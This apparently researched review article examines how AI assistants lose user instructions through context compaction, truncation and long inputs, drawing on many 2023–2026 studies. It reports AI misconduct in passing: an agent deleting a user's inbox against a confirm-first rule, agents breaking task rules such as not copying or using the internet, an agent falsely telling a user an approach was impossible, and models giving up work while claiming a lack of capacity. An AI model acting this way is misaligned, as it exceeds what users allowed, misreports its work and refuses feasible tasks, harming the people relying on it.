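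Chen deliberately made the summaries very short and always followed them with a request that tested the rule, so the 30 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real products. The violation rate was 28 percent when summaries were limited to 15 words and 7 percent when the limit was 300. However, the main test involved only one compaction. In a separate test with repeated compactions, the violation rate reached 78 percent after four rounds.

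### Summaries that change an instruction

Compaction can also change the meaning of an instruction. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied OpenClaw's summaries on 90 tasks in a set of simulated apps. They traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 runs, the agent was carrying out something written in the summary, and in 15 of those the summary had restated the task with a different meaning.

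In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those Leslie hadn't asked for. The summary looks complete, so a user who skimmed it would probably approve it.

This happens partly because summarising prompts call for more than a record. Of 29 prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used systems, 21 require decisions or next steps, so the summariser also has to work out what to do next. Two thirds of the open to-do items in OpenClaw's summaries had no source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. Many of these items may have been sensible plans, since the test didn't count the user's original request as a source. But the agent that reads the summary can't tell which items came from the user and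 which the summariser inferred.

Plans and decisions can disappear even when all the files are intact. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had found a way to do exactly what the user asked. Its history was compacted before it had built anything. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers replayed the session without compaction, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs.

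The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser didn't receive. A different method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as the standard summary did. This is a single case, with another model playing the user, but it resembles complaints Woolford and Suzuki collected from users about agents that revive rejected ideas, redo finished work, mix up who said what, or act on plans still awaiting approval.

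### Good work, missing rules

Despite these effects, compaction usually does not greatly reduce the quality of the work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long projects, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a piece of software, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored similarly whether it compacted about 15 times per run, at the lowest threshold, or twice, at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window, and its score on one of the three benchmarks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

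The summaries preserved the rules less well. The software task had three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summaries had lost 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. This happened even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Losses can accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one.

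On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. These differences may explain some of the rise over time. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted far less often than the other two at the lowest setting, so the later points on the curve may come mostly from the models whose summaries lacked the most rules.

Salle and colleagues report that cheating began before any compaction, but their more detailed breakdown shows that this holds for Claude Opus 4.6 and not for the GPT models. Of the 12 offending Claude runs, 10 broke a rule before the first compaction, which rules out lost rules as the trigger in those runs. Only 1 of the 21 offending GPT runs did. Most of the GPT violations came after a summary that had lost the rule in question, but those models' summaries lose most rules at nearly every compaction, so the timing is weak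 evidence that the loss caused the violations.

A more direct comparison found that agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases when the summary omitted it and in 0.3 percent when the summary kept it. With only 26 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. Chen found a much larger increase, from zero to 30 percent. A lost rule causes harm when something later in the conversation conflicts with it. Chen's users ask for the forbidden thing, whereas nobody asked these agents to cheat, and I think this is the main reason the results differ.

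### Why one study finds 17 percent and another 81

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions between people and agents from the SWE-chat collection. They found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary lost 19 percent of them, or 24.5 percent according to a second, stricter judging model. Both losses are much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues report, where only 17 percent of constraints were retained.

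| | Wang and colleagues | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 15, written by the researchers | 269, from real users |
| What they cover | How the assistant should behave | Behaviour, and also what to build |
| Conversations | Mostly joined together from several others | 44 real coding sessions |
| Position | The first user message | Wherever the user gave them |
| Summaries by | Mostly small open models | Claude Code |
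| Share kept | 17 percent | 81 percent |

Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as an instruction. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requests, such as adding a warning to a screen, and summaries lost only 6 percent of those. They lost 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of prohibitions. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" fits these last two categories, so it is fairer to compare retention rates of 17 percent and roughly 64 percent.

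Real instructions may be easier to keep because they relate to the work at hand, and users or agents may mention them again. A rule in the first of 128 joined conversations seems to belong to a finished topic. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on SWE-Natural, where the instructions were real and the sessions weren't joined, no setup that Wang and colleagues tested kept more than 28.6 percent.

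The remaining difference is the summariser, which I suspect matters most. GPT-5.4-mini kept several times as many instructions as the small open models, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the three rules was just as wide. The judging also differed, since Salle and colleagues accepted an instruction that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

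For chat assistant users, I would treat 17 percent as pessimistic and 81 percent as optimistic. The only figures for chat come from the joined conversations, and the better results come from coding, where the files help users a lot.

### Why users don't notice

The difference between feature requests and prohibitions also explains why the loss is easy to miss. An agent that forgets what it was building can check the files. Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks are forgiving because the goal is fixed and the progress is on disk. *You don't need long context* (2026) finds that agents can finish long tasks without keeping the whole history in view. A rule about how to work leaves no such record, so if it was stated only in the conversation, the agent has nowhere to look it up.

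Users judge an assistant by the work it hands over, so if the code runs and the report reads well, they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. But work that looks fine can hide broken rules. Salle and colleagues rescored runs on two of their benchmarks, giving a zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed level as compactions accumulated, while the rescored ones fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Longer runs also offer more opportunities to break a rule, so compaction may not be responsible for all of that decline.

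Losing a rule also has no effect until the rule is needed. In the real coding sessions, half of the lost constraints that the researchers could follow up never became relevant again. A user in such a session would have had a good experience and might have trusted the assistant more afterwards. Yue described something similar when she admitted to a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the small inbox had made her overconfident. By her account, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

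### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The obvious repair is to store the user's rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that does this. A small model checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction meant to last, and adds a one-sentence version of any it finds to a list. When the application compacts the conversation, it attaches the list to the summary.

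The list retained 90.3 percent of instructions on the chat histories, 93.7 percent on tool use and 95.1 percent on research. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The extra work took at most 13 seconds in total for a chat with about 257 user messages, and neither the main model nor the summariser needed changes.

These results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Every instruction began with "For the rest of this session", a clear signal that real users rarely give. The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails, where a miss can do the most harm. It scored 83 percent on these in chat. The extractor also only adds to its list. If a user forbids deleting files and later says "fine, delete them all", the old prohibition would still be on the list, and the model would have to work out which instruction applies.

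Chen tried a similar repair, which copies the rule word for word into the model input after every compaction. It took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. It didn't seem to make models overcautious either. In a separate test, three models completed 99 percent of permitted requests with the repair, compared with 90 percent when the rule appeared only in the full history.

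Some products already keep certain instructions in files. Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk after each compaction, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Folder-specific instructions are summarised with the rest of the conversation and reloaded when the agent next opens a matching file. The handbook advises users to move rules into the main file if they must persist, and to read the summary when the task is important.

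OpenClaw also has a file of this kind, but Yue's instruction was only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that after the deletions, the agent told her it would make her request a permanent rule and wrote the rule to its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. She could have put the instruction there herself at the start if she had known that the chat was the wrong place for it.

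Storing an instruction keeps it from being lost but doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the rule. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting emails, it is safer for the software to block the action until the user presses a button, because this works whether or not the instruction to wait is still in the model's context.

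## How answers get worse while the text is still in view

A model can fail to apply a rule that is still in its input. This is one form of in-window degradation, which depends on at least three factors: the text's position in the input, the amount of other text around it, and whether the user supplied the information all at once or in pieces. Researchers studied position first.

### Lost in the middle

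In 2023, context windows were growing from a few thousand tokens to as many as 100,000, but it was unclear how well models used the extra room. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph in Wikipedia. The model received each question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others looked plausible because they were the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage up and down the list and counted how often the model's reply included a correct answer.

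For comparison, they also asked the questions with no passages at all, and with only the passage that contained the answer. These are the results with 20 passages, in percent correct:

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 10th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
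| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the supplied passages, and least accurate when it was in the middle. With the answer in the middle, the model did slightly worse than when it was given no passages. The 20 passages totaled only about 2,900 tokens, which fit comfortably in the model's 4,000-token window.

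A larger window didn't help. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a window four times as large scored within 0.3 points of the original at every position. The size of the position effect varied a lot even among these early models. Claude-1.3 lost about 3 points in the middle, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22.

### Why position matters

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. In principle, attention can reach any token equally well, so the U shape needs an explanation, and Liu and colleagues tried several.

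One possible cause is that most chat models process text in one direction, so they go through all the passages before they reach the question. Putting the question both before and after the material made performance almost perfect on a simpler task, finding one entry in a list of random identifiers, but barely changed the results with passages. Flan-UL2, which can process its input in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the answer when the input was within the 2,048 tokens it had seen in training. Beyond that length, it also did worse when the answer was in the middle.

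MPT-30B showed the same U shape before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training doesn't seem to be the cause, although it was a possible one because its examples usually put the instruction first. If anything, the training reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes models' poor use of the middle of long inputs to their training data, which may not teach them that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained a small model on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model's performance dropped much less when the relevant information was in the middle. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm that training data caused the problem, because this kind of training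 might help whatever the cause.

The U shape has also changed since 2023. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than the start. This pattern is worse for chat assistant users than the U, because people tend to state their rules at the start.

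### Length on its own

The 2023 table also shows that adding passages lowered Claude-1.3's accuracy far more than changing the position of the right one. The model answered 76.1 percent of questions correctly when it had only the right passage, and no more than about 60 percent when it had 19 others as well, wherever the right one stood. However, the search system had picked those passages for their relevance, so the drop could come from confusion between passages as much as from the added length.

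Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of text length. The company tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it. In one version, the question was what writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma kept the question and the hidden sentence the same and increased the surrounding text across eight lengths.

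Accuracy fell as the text grew. It fell faster when the question and the answer had less in common, even though the better models handled those same pairs well in short texts. This matters for chat, where a user rarely repeats the exact words of an earlier message. Chroma also added near misses, such as advice from a professor when the question asked about a classmate. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Moving the hidden sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference.

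Chroma then ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models received either the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did significantly better with only the relevant parts. Letting models reason before answering raised scores in both cases, but they still did worse with the full history. Some of that difference may come from having to find the relevant messages rather than from length alone, but models have to do that in a long chat too.

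The errors differed between companies' models. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't provide the dates, although it did. A user who got this reply would reasonably conclude that the application had dropped the messages. GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer when near misses were present, which gives the user no hint of a problem.

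Chroma works on retrieval software, which selects short passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. But Chroma released its code. Anthropic, which sells million-token windows, also describes the same decline in its documentation.

### Information given a piece at a time

Users often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the answers. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rates and the target one at a time.

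Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms: the original, the original split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. Each model attempted every form of each instruction ten times. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

When the models received the pieces of the instruction as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance. Spreading the same pieces over several messages cut performance by 39 percent on average. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 with the conversation.

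Length can't explain most of the decline. Only the summarising task involved long inputs, and in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the decline began as soon as the information was split across two messages.

Laban and Hayashi also separated how good a model can be from how consistent it is. If S is the set of scores from ten attempts at one instruction, then

aptitude = P₉₀(S)

unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

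where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Between the single-message and multi-message versions, aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability more than doubled. In the multi-message version, the best and worst attempts at the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average. A user whose last piecemeal chat went well therefore can't infer much about the next one.

The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions, then build on their own wrong answer when the user provides the real details. A model that guessed how many snowballs Jay wanted might keep using that guess. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, which is a version of the 2023 position effect that occurs across turns. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third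 longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

Answers don't get worse on every task. When Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document two sentences at a time, quality didn't fall, because later sentences rarely change how to translate earlier ones.

In these tests, a language model played the user and supplied the next detail. Laban and Hayashi think the results understate the problem, since the test conversations always included all the necessary information by the end. But a real user might object to a wrong assumption immediately, which would make the 39 percent figure too high.

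Later papers differ on the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misreads what the user wants and hasn't lost any ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a piecemeal conversation as they would answer the complete instruction, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. This suggests the problem is a habit that training can correct, although the researchers note that frontier models still had it in May 2026.

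In the meantime, starting again works better than reminding the model. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-4o's scores were:

| How the user gave the information | Score |
|---|---|
| A piece at a time | 59.1 |
| A piece at a time, repeating all earlier pieces in each message | 65.3 |
| A piece at a time, then everything again at the end | 76.6 |
| Everything in one message, in a new chat | 90.9 |

A likely reason is that a reminder leaves the model's earlier wrong answers in the input, while a new chat removes them. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new chat. That summary could omit a standing instruction, just as compaction can, so the user should read it before relying on it.

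### Prohibitions that weaken without being deleted

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following rules as a conversation gets longer. An agent investigated a fault in a web application. In its second turn, it read a file with eight rules, three on what to include in every reply and five on what to avoid. The user then told it to keep investigating, and at a turn between 5 and 25 asked for a detailed report. The file stayed in the model's input throughout.

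The headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 percent. But these figures describe one prohibition, against bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3. The full results for that model are more mixed:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
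| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Compliance fell sharply for two prohibitions, fell slightly for one and held steady for two. Other models showed different patterns. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent, but it also ignored the audit marker requirement in more than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules perfectly in the same test. So it would be wrong to tell users that prohibitions fade while requirements last. The results do show that a model can follow a visible rule in the same reply that breaks another, which makes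 the lapse easy to overlook.

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, meaning that the rules get a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates. This explanation fits the finding that the number of tokens predicted failures better than the number of turns did. Gamage acknowledges that the model may instead be copying its own earlier style, since any bulleted list it has used becomes part of the conversation. The same copying helps the model follow a requirement, because every reply that contains the incident number is a reminder to include it.

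Nobody has shown that a rule such as "do not delete anything until I confirm" weakens in the same way. Gamage chose formatting rules because software can check them automatically, and notes that rules with real consequences still need testing. Chen found no violations of such rules while they were in view, including in one check of GLM-5.1 with an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. Gamage's conversations were much longer, reaching about 35,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues used far longer histories still, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes ignored ordinary user instructions that were in view. These results suggest that models follow serious rules in short conversations and ignore some instructions in very long ones, but there is little evidence on whether they follow serious rules in long conversations.

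### What current models do with a million tokens

Newer models handle long inputs far better than those of 2023, but they still lose accuracy. Agentpedia summarises the long-context results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. Most of the results are for Mythos 5. They come from GraphWalks, a test in which the model receives a network of randomly labelled points and has to follow the links outward from a starting point. The F1 score combines how many of the right points the model lists with how few wrong ones it adds, and 100 is perfect.

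On GraphWalks, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with inputs of up to a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Length may explain only part of the decline, because, as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input is also a larger network and a harder problem.

Comparing two tasks at the same length avoids that difficulty. On an easier GraphWalks task, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with inputs of up to a million tokens, 18 points more than on the first task. So the same model can be nearly perfect or noticeably unreliable at the same length, depending on what the user asks.

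Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of a million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same for the version released in November 2026. If the newer model uses that window better, the advertised size doesn't show it. Opus 4.8 also accepted the million-token inputs, but it scored 11 points lower on them than Mythos 5.

The older finding that most needs revision is that models miss information in the middle of a long text. This was true of several models in 2023, but later tests found either that models handle recent text best or that position makes little difference. Answers have continued to get worse with length across model generations, though the decline now starts later and is smaller on simple lookups. Models still had trouble in 2026 with information given piecemeal.

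The most recent test on dialogue, *DIALONG* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, October 2026), measures the effect of truncation and provides no evidence that answers get worse while the text is still in view. It used 100 conversations of about 3,700 tokens and asked models which of 40 statements about each part were true. Although it is recent, it tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with windows of about 4,000 tokens. Both models did well while the relevant part of the conversation was in view, and their accuracy fell sharply once the researchers cut it off to make the rest fit.

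### Why there is no moment to announce

An application has no event to report when a model overlooks text that is still in its input. It can count the tokens, but the count doesn't show whether the next answer will be wrong.

Gamage proposes a threshold, "Safe Turn Depth", the point at which compliance with a rule drops below 50 percent. It comes from a straight line between two measurements. If compliance is c₁ at turn t₁, the last measurement above 50 percent, and c₂ at turn t₂, the first below it, then

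safe depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 50) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

For Mistral Large 3 and the bullet-point rule, compliance was 53 percent at turn 10 and 37 percent at turn 13, so the safe depth is 10 + 3/16 × 3, or about 10.6 turns. The word "safe" overstates the model's reliability, since by then it breaks the rule about half the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns.

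Even a precise figure would apply to only one model and one rule. Qwen 3.5's safe depth for the same rule was 7.1 turns, and Gemma 4 never reached the threshold. Safe depth also depends on what else is in the input. When Gamage added the descriptions of 20 more tools, Qwen's compliance had fallen to 10 percent by turn 5. Users of a chat assistant don't see tool descriptions, so two people with identical transcripts could be getting very different rates of compliance.

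This makes a simple warning hard to design. A warning that "answers may be less reliable" after 100,000 tokens would come too early for someone looking up a single fact with a strong model, and much too late for someone using Mistral Large 3 with a rule against bullet points. Gamage puts the safe depth in that second case at about 15,000 tokens. A meter showing how full the window is would be no better, because 15,000 tokens fills only 12 percent of a 128,000-token window and the user would appear to have plenty of room. When someone adds details over several messages, answers can start to get worse at the second message, when almost any meter would read close to zero.

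The notice is also hard to word. A warning that the assistant "may make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't tell users about this particular problem. An accurate notice would have to say that the assistant still has the whole conversation but may overlook parts of it, a combination most users have no reason to expect.

Companies could still disclose more than the window size. They could publish a model's accuracy at several context lengths on ordinary tasks, such as finding an earlier message, following a rule from the first message, or combining details from ten messages. Anthropic's GraphWalks scores are a start, but they measure how well a model follows links between random labels, which won't help someone judge whether an assistant will remember a nut allergy. A product could also base its advice on what the user is doing instead of on a token count, for example by showing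 the user's standing instructions again before an action that is hard to undo.

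## What the assistant itself can know and say about missing context

A user who suspects that an assistant has lost an instruction may ask it. Whether the model can answer accurately depends on what signs of the loss its input contains. Plain truncation leaves none, compaction leaves a summary, and an application can add other signs, such as a count of the tokens in use.

### Why a model can't detect plain truncation

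The text a model receives from a truncated conversation can be identical to the text of a complete conversation that began later. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on storing long agent histories, notes that compaction can similarly reduce two different histories to the same summary, and that a model with only the summary can't answer questions about what differed between them.

Suppose that Ana's chat has lost the rule about deleting, and that Ben's is complete but matches what remains of Ana's. Each asks, "Is this the start of our conversation?" The model says yes to both with the same probability p. It is right with probability p for Ben and 1 − p for Ana, so its average accuracy is

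(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50 percent

A more capable model can't do better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases. If most conversations are like Ben's, a model that always answers yes will usually be right, but it will be wrong every time for users like Ana.

Some truncated conversations contain clues that text is missing. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) distinguishes self-contained messages, which the assistant can answer from the message alone, from referential ones, which depend on something in its previous reply. "Make the second paragraph shorter" is referential, so if the model input contains no draft, the model has good reason to suspect a gap. "Suggest a dessert" is self-contained and gives no clue, even if the missing text mentioned a nut allergy. The second loss is more dangerous because the assistant could suggest a dessert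 that contains nuts.

In an example from the same paper, an application drops the assistant's earlier replies, including one that recommended a restart. The assistant then recommends a restart again, and only the user can see that the advice is repeated.

### Models overlook gaps even with the original in view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on an easier task than detecting truncation. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to code, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

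The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Spotting additions was much easier. The three models tested on poems with lines from *Harry Potter* inserted, instead of lines removed, scored about 99.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention works on tokens that are present, so a gap gives it nothing to attend to. In support of this, models' scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when they put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. The tested models are from 2025, and newer ones may be much better at comparing two texts. But in a truncated chat, even a better model has no original to compare with.

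AI systems that check clinical notes have similar trouble with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a panel confirmed 32.2 percent of suspected wrong doses, compared with 6.1 percent of suspected omissions. Placeholders can't help this kind of checker, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing. A chat application is better able to insert them because it removed the text itself.

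### What an application can tell the model

After compaction, the application usually labels the summary. Woolford and Suzuki compare the labels in two coding agents. Pi's label is one sentence stating that a summary has replaced the earlier history. Claude Code's label also states that the latest messages are word for word and that the summary may be out of date because the summariser hadn't seen them. It includes the location of the full transcript.

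Woolford and Suzuki's compaction method gives the agent guidance on what kinds of content were removed, how far to trust what remains and how to recover the rest. Without this guidance, the agent stuck to its earlier plan somewhat less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test didn't measure whether such guidance makes an assistant more open with users about what it has lost.

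Even a full label can't list the summary's mistakes, because errors introduced by compaction can't be detected from the compacted text alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026).

An application or service can also show the model how much space it has in its context window. Anthropic calls this "context awareness" and provides it for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5. The system instructions include the size of the window, and after each tool call the model gets an updated count, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used.

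Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 and later don't receive these updates. Developers can instead give them a task budget, which shows the model a running countdown as it works on one user message. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 on a security audit. That total includes the text it generates and the tool results it reads, but not the history that the application resends with every request. The countdown therefore measures work done, so an agent could have most of its budget left when its context window is nearly full.

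A count of the tokens in use doesn't reveal truncation either. In the illustrative chat, the application keeps 20,000 tokens of conversation and each exchange takes 500. The retained conversation comes to 19,600 tokens at the 40th question, when nothing is missing, and is the same length at the 41st, when the application has dropped the first exchange, and at the 300th, when it has dropped 260. If the model had the application's limit, a count this close to it could indicate a possible loss but couldn't confirm one.

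Some systems give the model even less information. The system in *Editing as Language* (2026) reminds the model to tidy its context when the context reaches 70 percent of the budget and again at 95 percent, but deliberately leaves the numbers out of the reminders. A model with only these reminders could tell a user that the conversation was getting long, but not how much room was left.

The most useful thing to give the model is access to the stored conversation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window and lets the model request any part of it, for example to reread what led up to an action.

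| What the application provides | What the model can truthfully report | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after plain truncation | The earliest message it has | Whether anything came before it |
| A token count | How full the window is | Whether any messages have gone |
| A placeholder for dropped messages | That messages are missing, and where | What they contained |
| A labelled summary | That it is working from a summary | What the summary omits or distorts |
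| Access to the stored conversation | The original wording, if it looks in the right place | Anything it didn't look up |

### How well models judge the space they have left

A model that isn't given a token count has to estimate the length of its input. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. For the longer inputs, the models tended to repeat a few figures, such as 6.2K, 9.8K and 10.4K. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually guessed too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Putting a token count partway through the input improved the estimates, especially when the count was near the end.

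ChatGPT estimated for a TechRadar reporter that a chat was 60 to 80 percent full, while saying that it couldn't see the count. The estimate may have been close, but one exchange can't show how reliable such estimates are. Even a good estimate of the text in view would miss anything the application had already dropped, and the assistant would need to know how much conversation the product keeps to turn that estimate into a percentage.

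Models also misjudge how many tokens a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models on four kinds of task. After each step, they told the model what it had used and asked it to estimate a range for what it still needed, or to declare the task impossible. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. In runs that failed, models still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

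The opposite error, called "context anxiety", is when a model cuts work short as it nears what it estimates to be its context limit. Anthropic found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compaction wasn't enough to fix it, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't cut work short in this way, so the resets became unnecessary. Sonnet 4.5 had the problem even though it receives token counts, so an accurate count doesn't guarantee that a model will use its context sensibly.

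*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The largest version had 12 disks and needed at least 4,095 moves, still within the models' token limits. The researchers separated failures in which the model gave up, claiming it lacked the capacity, from those in which it tried and got the puzzle wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

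Models overestimated the number of tokens their answers took by about 24 percent when they expressed this worry and underestimated it by 19 percent when they didn't. The underestimate fits the optimism that Lin and colleagues found.

Newer models can still compact their history long before they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tests models that decide for themselves when to compact. Unless the instructions suggested waiting until the window was 85 percent full, Claude Opus typically first compacted at 16 percent of a 128,000-token budget, and Kimi at 29 percent. According to the paper, many models are trained to keep their context short, so compacting early may reflect that training rather than a misjudgment of the space left. Either way, the extra compactions could drop rules the user has set. An assistant's remark that a chat is nearly full, or has plenty of room,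 is also weak evidence unless the application supplied the figure.

### When a remnant is worse than nothing

If the relevant text is gone, a good assistant would admit that it can't answer. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether this depends on what remains in memory. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, but a false note gives the pens subtotal as $27. The model arrives at a total of $55 instead of $46, and later turns build on the mistake. A new session then starts with only a short note from the old one, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to recheck.

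Kwon compared three kinds of note. A "lossy" note keeps the wrong total and drops the prices and quantities, a "source-first" note does the reverse, and a blank note keeps neither. The main arithmetic test used 32 problems, with three attempts at each.

Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time with the source-first note and always declined to answer with the blank note. With the lossy note, neither ever answered correctly. Llama gave a wrong answer 17 percent of the time and Grok 57 percent, and all of Grok's wrong answers were the old total.

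The paper's subtitle is "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", but this was true for only four of the eight models when they could reply freely. The four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer with either note. However, when Kwon made them fill in a field that accepted only a number, as software often does when a model calls a tool, they usually entered the old wrong total:

| Model, with the lossy note | Wrong answer in a free reply | Old total in a number-only field |
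|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
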